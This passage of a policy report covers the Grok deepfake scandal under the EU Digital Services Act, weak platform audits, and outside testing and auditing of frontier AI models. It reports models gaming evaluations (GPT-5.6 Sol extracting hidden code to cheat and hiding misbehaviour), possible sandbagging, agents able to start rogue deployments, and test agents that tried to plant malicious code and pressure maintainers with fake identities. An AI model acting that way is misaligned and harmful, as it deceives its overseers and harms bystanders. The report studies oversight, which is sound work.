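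*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material. The CCDH's count does not establish this, because it classed an image as sexualised if, for instance, it showed someone in underwear or swimwear, and some of those images may fall outside the legal definition.

### What X changed

Grok's account posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, 2026), though a chatbot's output is hardly a company statement. X's spokesperson put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (TechSpot, *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour*, 2026).

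On 8 January X limited image generation to paying users, and the following week it said it no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. But Grok's separate app and website could still generate far more explicit images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

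The restrictions did not end the abuse on X either. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. They could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexualised pictures of real people made at a user's request, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or about 3% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture and so may have consented, but the rate is still about 3% without them.

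That 3% can't be compared with the 65% from January, because the Delft researchers counted an image only if someone had asked for an intimate picture and Grok had complied. They also had just one person review the flagged cases, to spare others from seeing them. Still, they found weaknesses that X could have found for itself. Many users got what they wanted by asking for small edits, such as sheerer fabric or a shorter hem, which a filter for words like "naked" would miss. Nine accounts also accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases.

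### The duty to assess before launch

The DSA's strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated X, then called Twitter, as a very large online platform in April 2023, which made it subject to these rules.

- **Assessment (Article 34).** The platform must identify and analyse the systemic risks of its service every year. It must also do so before it deploys any function likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks.
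- **Mitigation (Article 35).** It must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds.
- **Audit (Article 37).** At least once a year, it must hire and pay an independent auditor to check its compliance, and later publish the audit report.

Under the DSA, "systemic risk" includes the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, minors, public health and democratic debate. Unlike the AI Act, the DSA does not require a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced models. X therefore could not excuse itself by pointing out that cheap "nudify" apps already existed.

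Grok's launch shows why an assessor needs to examine the model and its setting together. Fontana and colleagues describe how people making sexualised images of someone used to have to find a tool, obtain a photo of the victim, generate the picture in private, and then publish it somewhere else. On X, a user could do all four with a single reply. Testing the image model alone would have revealed that it could be used to undress people, but not that strangers could do this under a girl's own post, in front of her friends. A human rights assessor might have foreseen the humiliation without knowing which requests Grok would refuse. The two kinds of work would have been easy to combine here, because experts on abuse could have suggested the obvious requests for red-teamers to try.

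The harm was also foreseeable. According to TechSpot, xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content to Grok the previous August.

### The Commission's case against X

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X diligently assessed and mitigated the risks of building Grok into its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. The Commission said these risks "seem to have materialised". It is also examining whether X carried out a separate assessment of Grok's functions, and sent it to the Commission, before deploying them.

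Neither failure is established, because opening proceedings does not prejudge the outcome. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that the failures, if proven, would breach Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the Act. An official told reporters that X's countermeasures had not convinced the Commission, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*. The Commission also extended a December 2023 investigation into the systems that choose which posts users see, because X had announced it would base them on Grok.

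X's published assessments support the Commission's suspicions. Vergnolle read three annual reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. The omission is hardest to defend in the August 2025 report, because by then Grok had been part of X for about eight months. In a study she has yet to publish, Vergnolle argues that X had to assess all three variants of Grok because each is either part of X or a "related system". X might argue that Grok is a separate service. Vergnolle is plainly right about the account that replies to posts on X, but less obviously right about the standalone app. The Commission's decision could settle which variants X has to assess.

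One of X's reports also classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because the company judged that its own safeguards had the risk under control. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a harm this severe would come first, however unlikely the company thought it was.

As of early December 2026, the Commission has not decided the Grok case. It can fine a platform up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025, after a two-year investigation, it fined X €120 million in a separate case about transparency, including misleading blue checkmarks. According to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026), X has asked an EU court to annul that fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge. A decision against X over Grok would probably meet the same resistance.

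Other governments moved faster, with Britain, India, Malaysia, Brazil and Australia among those that opened investigations in January. French ministers reported X to prosecutors, and India's IT ministry ordered X to remove obscene material, according to Zeale's *Global backlash mounts over Musk's Grok AI*. SpaceDaily reported that several countries banned Grok.

The EU has since banned AI "nudification" tools, with effect from the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced the existing one. A ban is easier to enforce, though, because the regulator need only show that a tool undresses people in images, not that a company's risk assessment was careless. However, the ban covers only one well-known harm, while a duty to assess risks is supposed to identify new ones.

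### What the auditors concluded

Nineteen platforms and search engines published DSA audits in late 2024, and all except Wikipedia received a negative overall opinion, according to Gjorgjiev (2026). In the second round, a year later, 19 of 21 did. The exceptions were the pornography site Stripchat, which received a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat, which received a positive one "with comments". Two more companies, the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not published an audit.

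But a platform can receive a negative overall opinion for falling short on a few of its many obligations. Counting each obligation separately, KPMG (2026) found much better results:

| Opinions on individual obligations | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG audits platforms under the DSA, so it has an interest in showing that the audits bring improvement. Each column adds up to 100%, so the figures also appear to leave out the obligations on which auditors gave no opinion, which include some of the most important ones.

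*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round audits for Articles 34 and 35, the duties at issue in the Grok case. Most opinions were positive or positive with comments, and only X received any negative ones. For AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the auditors declined to judge because the Commission was already investigating. An industry group whose members include the auditors EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had recommended this because the Commission might hold evidence the auditor had not seen.

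*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) argues that nothing in Article 37 permits auditors to skip an obligation for this reason. EY skipped 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, even though it stated that Facebook had cooperated fully. This practice removes outside scrutiny from the areas where the regulator has seen signs of trouble. The auditors' caution is understandable, since a regulator's finding could later contradict them and expose them to a lawsuit, but any auditor may turn out to be wrong.

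Where auditors did judge the risk assessments, they mostly checked whether the platform had a documented process and had matched each risk to a measure. They seldom asked whether it had missed a risk or rated one too low. Albert reports that at least three audits covered the duty to assess a new function before launch, which bears directly on Grok. The auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do these assessments, but none said that a particular launch should have had one.

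EY's agreement with Meta also ruled out opinions on what the law means, so EY assessed Facebook against the text of the Act, supplemented by Meta's own definitions of words such as "promptly". Holznagel objects that an auditor who adopts the company's reading of a law checks whether the company complies with its own interpretation.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compares the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three rules about algorithms. One forbids advertising based on profiles of users whom the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Facebook's auditor accepted the age users had typed in as reasonable certainty. YouTube's auditor wrote that it had validated how the platform tells minors from adults, but gave no method or error rate, and both platforms passed. On a rule about letting users change their recommendations, TikTok's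 auditor admitted it lacked the evidence to tell whether the settings had worked throughout the year, and TikTok got a worse result. A platform can therefore look worse because its auditor was more candid about gaps in the evidence. The comparison used only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain better tests.

They propose that auditors create simulated users and record how the platform responds. For Grok, an auditor could have opened a few accounts, posted photos of consenting adults and asked for the edits that thousands of people later requested. This resembles red-teaming of frontier models, and it needs far less access to the company than an inspection of its internal controls.

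Other outside reviews are also critical. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied the audits of 19 platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors verified what companies disclose. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil liberties groups Liberties and EPD, looked at elections and public debate and concluded that platforms had used their second round of risk assessments to consolidate the first rather than learn from it. The Commission was more positive, at least at first. Bertuzzi (2024), in *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*, reported that a Commission official said in November 2024 that auditors had worked "diligently" and that many companies were already correcting themselves. The fall in negative opinions fits that view, but it could also mean that companies have learned what auditors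 want to see.

### X replaces its auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow the industry group's advice. Albert recounts that FTI judged X's risk management despite the Commission's investigation and found that X had not properly examined how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but never provided the document. X then refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that they might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. It hired BDO for the next audit, and BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

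Changing auditors is not suspicious in itself, and some EU audit rules require it from time to time. But only X and AliExpress did so between the first two rounds, and X replaced FTI, which had been critical, with an auditor whose industry group advised against judging the disputed points. X had paid FTI too, so payment alone did not make FTI lenient, although experiments with other auditors show that payment can matter. X's freedom to ignore FTI's findings and then replace the firm weakened the audit.

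BDO's audit covered the period from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, according to X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2025). BDO could have asked why X's risk assessment left out the chatbot, but it could not have examined the image-editing feature, which appeared six months after the period ended. A later yearly audit could cover the launch, but only long after the harm. The Commission was investigating by then, so an auditor who followed the industry's advice would decline to judge the launch. Only the company's own assessment could have come in time, and the Act does not require anyone outside the company to review it before launch.

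The Commission can examine the substance of a risk assessment where auditors have not. On 3 December 2026 it provisionally found that Meta had failed to properly assess the risk of scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. The Commission reached this provisional view more than two and a half years after opening the case.

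### ChatGPT comes under the Act

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated separately, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026), whereas Grok came under the Act as part of X. ChatGPT had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI must comply by January 2027 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026).

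OpenAI will then have to assess how ChatGPT affects fundamental rights, minors and users' well-being, and pay an auditor to check its compliance every year. These duties fill part of the gap that the AI Act leaves between developers and deployers. It is less clear how far they extend to uses of ChatGPT other than search. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many such questions to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

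Smaller chatbots remain outside these rules. The assistant for teenagers described in connection with HUDERIA has 8 million users, and that number would have to grow more than fivefold before Article 34 required its developer to carry out a risk assessment.

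## Outside testing of frontier models by institutes and non-profits

A small number of government institutes and non-profits test frontier models directly, often before release. Auditors under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, mostly read documents and examine a platform after it has launched a product. Developers usually give the testers access voluntarily, so the terms of each agreement determine what the testers can find out and how much of it the public learns.

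### The testers and their funding

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that aims to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. AISI tests what models can do in biology, chemistry and hacking, tries to break their safeguards, and looks for misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users intended). In 2025 it examined an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 for misalignment, and in February 2026 it published an automated way of generating jailbreaks against the best-defended models.

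The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the US standards agency. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before release. METR, a non-profit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them.

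Outside groups do a minority of the testing of frontier models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside testers appeared repeatedly, and developers had funded some of the groups that helped evaluate their models.

METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier companies' employees. Its donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and AISI. But the companies let it use their models extensively for free, and it cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's consent. Of the 15 model evaluation reports listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 involved the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose weights anyone could download.

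### One test from agreement to publication

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR access to the final version and a "railfree" version through an API, which kept the models on OpenAI's own computers. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk.

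The main test estimated the model's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating:

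| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, because the long-term trend and other benchmark scores suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so an outside evaluator's conclusion may depend on the company's results even when the evaluator runs its own experiment.

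The model also concealed misbehaviour, but METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such incidents. A later model that showed less misbehaviour might worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Checking that would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing does not provide.

OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's write-up, which was published on 26 June 2026. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

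OpenAI, not METR, decided whether the results were good enough for release. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says outside evaluations provide additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards, which is very different from approving a product. Governments can occasionally overrule a developer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that in June the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, and that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

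### What a tester can conclude from each level of access

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. With black-box access, the tester sends the model prompts and reads its responses. Grey-box access also lets the tester see some of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and fine-tune it, meaning train it further on chosen examples. White-box access gives the tester access to all the model's internal calculations.

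| Level | What the tester gets | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box access, including to versions without safety training; basic information; at least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses. Finding none gives only basic assurance |
| 2 | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities, the responses of safety filters and a detailed account of the company's own tests | A more reliable upper estimate of what the model can do, and how well its safeguards resist targeted attacks |
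| 3 | Also white-box access, a breakdown of the training data and the company's full test reports; more than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate available, including signs of hidden abilities, and whether the company's reported results hold up |

Suppose a model does badly on questions about viruses. At level 1, the tester cannot easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge, needs better prompting or is underperforming on purpose. At level 2, the tester can fine-tune it on similar questions, and a sudden jump in its score would suggest that it already had the knowledge. At level 3, the tester can also look inside the model for signs that it recognised the right answer but gave another. One success is enough to show a dangerous ability at any level, so greater access matters most when the tester finds no dangerous ability.

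METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was close to level 1. AISI and CAISI have had some elements of level 2 access. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave both bodies several versions of their safety filters, the scores those filters produced, and details of known weaknesses. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed frontier model.

Time is often the tighter limit on outside testing. Apollo and AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, far short of the Code's 20 business days. Apollo was concerned that the model's rate of deception might have been low because it knew it was being tested. A week leaves little time to design new tests that could resolve this concern, or to repeat tests that went wrong.

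Charnock and colleagues consider level 1 suitable for minor updates, level 2 for significant jumps in capability, and level 3 for even larger jumps or when release depends on the result. These levels are their own reading of the Code. Companies object that deeper access could leak trade secrets or ways around their safeguards, and word probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design. API access prevents evaluators from taking the weights, but they still have to protect what they learn. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames for the most sensitive work. METR also disclosed that attackers stole an API key for public models from it in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

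### Assessing four companies

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried to look beyond single models by assessing whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them hard to shut down.

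METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR corrected some details in response, but the companies had no right to approve the text. METR therefore had more editorial independence than in the GPT-5.6 Sol test three months later, when OpenAI could block conclusions.

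The companies kept a good deal of control in other ways. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information, and readers would never have known it had taken part. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that it needed good relations with the companies and so did not contest many redactions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and in some cases left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

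That candour makes the report more credible, but it also shows that an assessor that takes no fee can still depend on the companies it assesses. A company that dislikes METR's conclusions can refuse to take part next time, and METR cannot compel it. *total research transparency would be nice*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who had just run a long assessment of this kind, complains that evaluators must justify in advance why each piece of information they want to publish bears on misalignment. Human rights assessors are less constrained because much of their evidence comes from people outside the company, who don't need permission to speak.

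METR ran a second assessment from August to October 2026 and also published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Other evaluators have worked inside the companies.

### Reviewing a company's own risk report

In some outside assessments, the reviewer does little or no new testing and instead looks for weaknesses in the company's written argument that its model is safe enough. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. For each major claim, METR assessed whether Anthropic had presented enough information and sound reasoning, and said whether it agreed.

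METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". One claim supporting this conclusion was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR was uncertain about this claim, partly because the model might recognise the tests as artificial. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and its answers led METR to drop some objections and soften others. The answers also revealed methodological problems with one of Anthropic's experiments, in which the model's true performance was probably lower than the reported score.

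METR read the unredacted report and judged each of the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It agreed that publishing them would do Anthropic some harm and that the public would learn little from them, although it thought some information from one passage could be published. A similar review would have been useful for Meta's India assessment, because an outsider who had read Foley Hoag's full report could have told the public whether security concerns justified withholding it.

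A second review shows the procedure in more detail. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the work went as follows:

- **6 March:** Anthropic shared non-public evidence with a small METR team, which could question its staff in a joint chat channel.
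- **25 March:** METR sent a draft list of disagreements.
- **14 April:** METR sent a draft of its review.
- **27 April:** METR sent two final versions, one on the report as it stood and one assuming that Anthropic would make certain corrections.
- **8 May:** METR published both.

Anthropic's main evidence on Opus 4.6 was a survey of 16 employees, because the model had scored too highly on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey did not distinguish a 1% chance from a 45% chance. Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned through correspondence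 with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR judged the evidence inadequate but still agreed with the conclusion about Opus 4.6, because its own tests and months of public use had given no sign that the model could automate research. That reasoning is sound in this case, but a reviewer of an unreleased model would have no public use to rely on and would have to withhold agreement if the evidence were equally weak.

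Anthropic could have vetoed publication, a right METR wants to remove from future agreements. However, Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if it had never appeared. With the silent exit in the Frontier Risk Report, outsiders had no such clue. Reviews have since become more regular, and METR published two of Anthropic's August risk report, in October and November.

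A review of a company's own risk argument has a narrower scope than an independent assessment because the company chooses the subject and makes the first argument. METR can point out a missing step, as it did when it objected that AI might greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it. But if the argument is about catastrophe, METR is less likely to raise a different kind of harm, such as discrimination.

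### Whether companies act on the findings

Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence that outside tests change what companies do. Their paper, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026, covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers extracted 1,120 findings and classed 211 of them as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

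For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no published company response that was specific, proportionate and attributed to the finding. Such a response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The researchers found some government policy response to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have addressed some of the problems counted in the 86%. A developer may fix a jailbreak quietly because announcing the details could help attackers, or improve its safeguards without crediting anyone. The figure also depends on the researchers' judgment of which responses were proportionate. But outsiders cannot check an undocumented fix, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to provide independent assurance. The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems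 and verifying the fixes, modelled on the oversight of industries such as drugs and energy.

As a simpler first step, AI testers could follow human rights practice by numbering their main findings and asking the developer to reply to each in public, with technical details withheld until a fix is in place. Meta replied in public to each of BSR's recommendations on Israel and Palestine, which let readers see where Meta's own account was too generous.

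### Grading companies from public documents

An assessor who relies mainly on published evidence needs no agreement with the company. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades nine developers in this way. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas. The institute averaged the experts' grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

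| Company | Overall grade | Current harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F |

The index covers companies even if they refuse access, including developers that publish almost nothing. It also makes the comparisons that METR avoided and tracks changes over time. The reviewers noted, for instance, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models came close to dangerous thresholds.

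But the experts cannot see what a company keeps private, so a low grade may reflect poor disclosure as well as poor safety. Mistral received an F partly because it had published no safety framework, although it had signed the whole EU Code. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own agenda. A company's record on voluntary commitments includes whether it answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

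Published documents are much more useful for checking whether a company has a policy than for finding out what an unreleased model can do. The public report did not reveal that a survey answer was missing, and METR learned this only because Anthropic told it privately.

### The July 2026 test and its bystanders

A test can itself harm people. From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents in an AISI hacking evaluation acted against real people and organisations, according to the institute's technical report as quoted by Willison (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do, including in the hands of an attacker. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers three days after the activity began.

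AISI had run the exercise 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, as quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Out-Law reports, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project and created fake identities to pressure the people running it. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

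The project's maintainers were rights-holders who had not agreed to take part in a test. AISI is part of the British state, which has its own duties towards the maintainers, and it chose the conditions that let the agents reach them. The developers' models chose the targets, but a tester that switches off safeguards takes on much of the responsibility for what follows.

Private testers face the same problem. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a mistake by the testing company Irregular gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 unintended internet access. The model broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes.

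Giving a model internet access during testing is useful because it may behave differently in an artificial environment. But testers can often simulate the internet, and where they can't, they should watch the agents live and be able to stop them immediately. Nolan reports that AISI is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack.

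Testers should also tell the people their agents have targeted, help repair any damage and publish what happened. AISI published its account a week after discovering the activity, and MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that AISI changed its testing procedures. But AISI was investigating its own conduct. Universities normally require ethics approval before researchers experiment on people, and somebody outside the testing team should approve any test that could reach strangers.

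### Which rights the tests cover

These programmes mainly protect the rights to life and security. They test for loss of control and for whether models can help with biological weapons or large-scale hacking, all of which could kill or injure many people. AISI researchers have also measured how well chatbots change people's political opinions, which bears on freedom of thought. Outside tests run before release largely omit discrimination, privacy, labour rights and access to public services.

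METR explains its priorities by the speed and scale of the danger. It argues that if AI systems became more capable than people and pursued conflicting goals, events could move too quickly for anyone to respond, so the world needs early warnings. The government chose AISI's priorities. When it changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. There is also a practical case for this division of work, since anyone with an account can test a released model for bias, but few outsiders can test a model for dangerous abilities before release.

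These reasons justify putting catastrophic risks first, as the severity rule in the UN Guiding Principles would. They are weaker grounds for leaving out other rights, because people may suffer discrimination or abuse before anyone tests a released product, as Grok's victims did. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht gives a less flattering explanation for the focus on capabilities: frightening discoveries about new models attract attention in the media and on social media. Funding may reinforce this focus, since *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the money comes from a small group of recurring sources.

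The Future of Life Institute's index covers more everyday harms. Its current-harms grade includes user privacy, safety benchmarks, serious incidents and military use. Yet none of its 37 indicators measures whether a company has assessed its impact on human rights or consulted the people affected. Meta, which has a human rights policy and has published assessments, got a D- for current harms.

Testers could add tests for some human rights at little cost, because the access they already negotiate would be enough. With level 1 access, they could give a model pairs of job applications that differ only in signs of the applicant's first language and compare its ratings. With level 2 access, they could also compare word probabilities, which would reveal smaller differences than the ratings alone. Testers would need advice from discrimination lawyers and affected groups on what to compare, and a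 funder or government willing to pay for the work.

Other harms depend on how customers use the model, and no test before release can find them. The Future of Life Institute describes a strike in the US campaign against Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. When journalists asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the company's possible role, he said he did not know how the military had used its system. An assessor would need records from the military and testimony from survivors to find out.

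## A proposal for auditing frontier AI companies

Developers negotiate each outside test separately, so an assessor's freedom to publish varies from one test to the next. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing these one-off deals with regular audits of whole companies. Miles Brundage, who once worked on policy at OpenAI, now works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing. Some of the 48 authors belong to METR and Apollo Research, which could conduct the audits. Not every author endorses every claim.

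In a frontier AI audit, outsiders verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep but secure access to non-public information. The proposal applies to developers whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best, and mainly to those that keep their model weights private. It excludes companies that only deploy other developers' models.

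### Why publishing more is not enough

A company has good reasons to keep some details secret, such as how it tests whether a model can help build a weapon. Much of what it does publish takes an expert to interpret, and readers often cannot tell how it ran a test or whether it softened a bad result. The most dangerous model may also be one that only the company's own staff use, so outsiders cannot try it.

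Companies also have a conflict of interest, because the staff who judge whether a model is safe work for a business that wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments doing the auditing themselves could hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, as in financial auditing.

Readers of an audit would still have to trust conclusions drawn from evidence they cannot see. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls this "evidence-laundering" in a post on the forum LessWrong, but does not mean it as an insult. The proposal has some protections against abuse. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the auditor would attest that the public summary was fair. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the key steps.

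How much the summary reveals will be contentious. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, citing trade secrets, have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish.

### What an audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover at least four kinds of risk:

- **Intentional misuse**, such as cyberattacks, weapons, fraud and sexual images of people who did not consent.
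- **Unintended behaviour**, from an agent that deletes critical files to the loss of human control.
- **Information security**, including theft of model weights and leaks of users' data.
- **Emergent social phenomena**, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

They compared this list with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The list covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. This is a limited check, because the database contains only harms that somebody noticed and reported. A job applicant may never find out, for example, that a model marked her down for her grammar. The list also leaves out what the paper calls structural risks, such as economic upheaval and people losing skills because they rely on AI.

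Auditors would examine the company's models, its computing hardware and its decision-making together, because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead. After X restricted Grok's public account, for example, an audit of that account alone could have passed it and missed the less restricted app. A company may also loosen a filter after the audit, or protect its model weights poorly even though its public product is well guarded. An unexplained gap in the records of computing use could point to a model the auditors do not know about.

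### The four assurance levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions. They do not grade the company's safety, so an audit with a high level could still conclude that a company's safeguards are poor. The levels rate the whole audit, including access to staff and records as well as to the model.

At **AAL-1 (limited assurance)**, one auditing organisation studies one system, typically for a few weeks. The auditor tests several versions through an API, reads the model's chain of thought and can switch off the safety filters. It interviews key staff but mostly accepts the company's written statements, for example about training. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but not whether employees follow the documents they show the auditor. Readers may conclude that an outsider found no glaring problem in that system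 at that time, but can infer little about the rest of the company.

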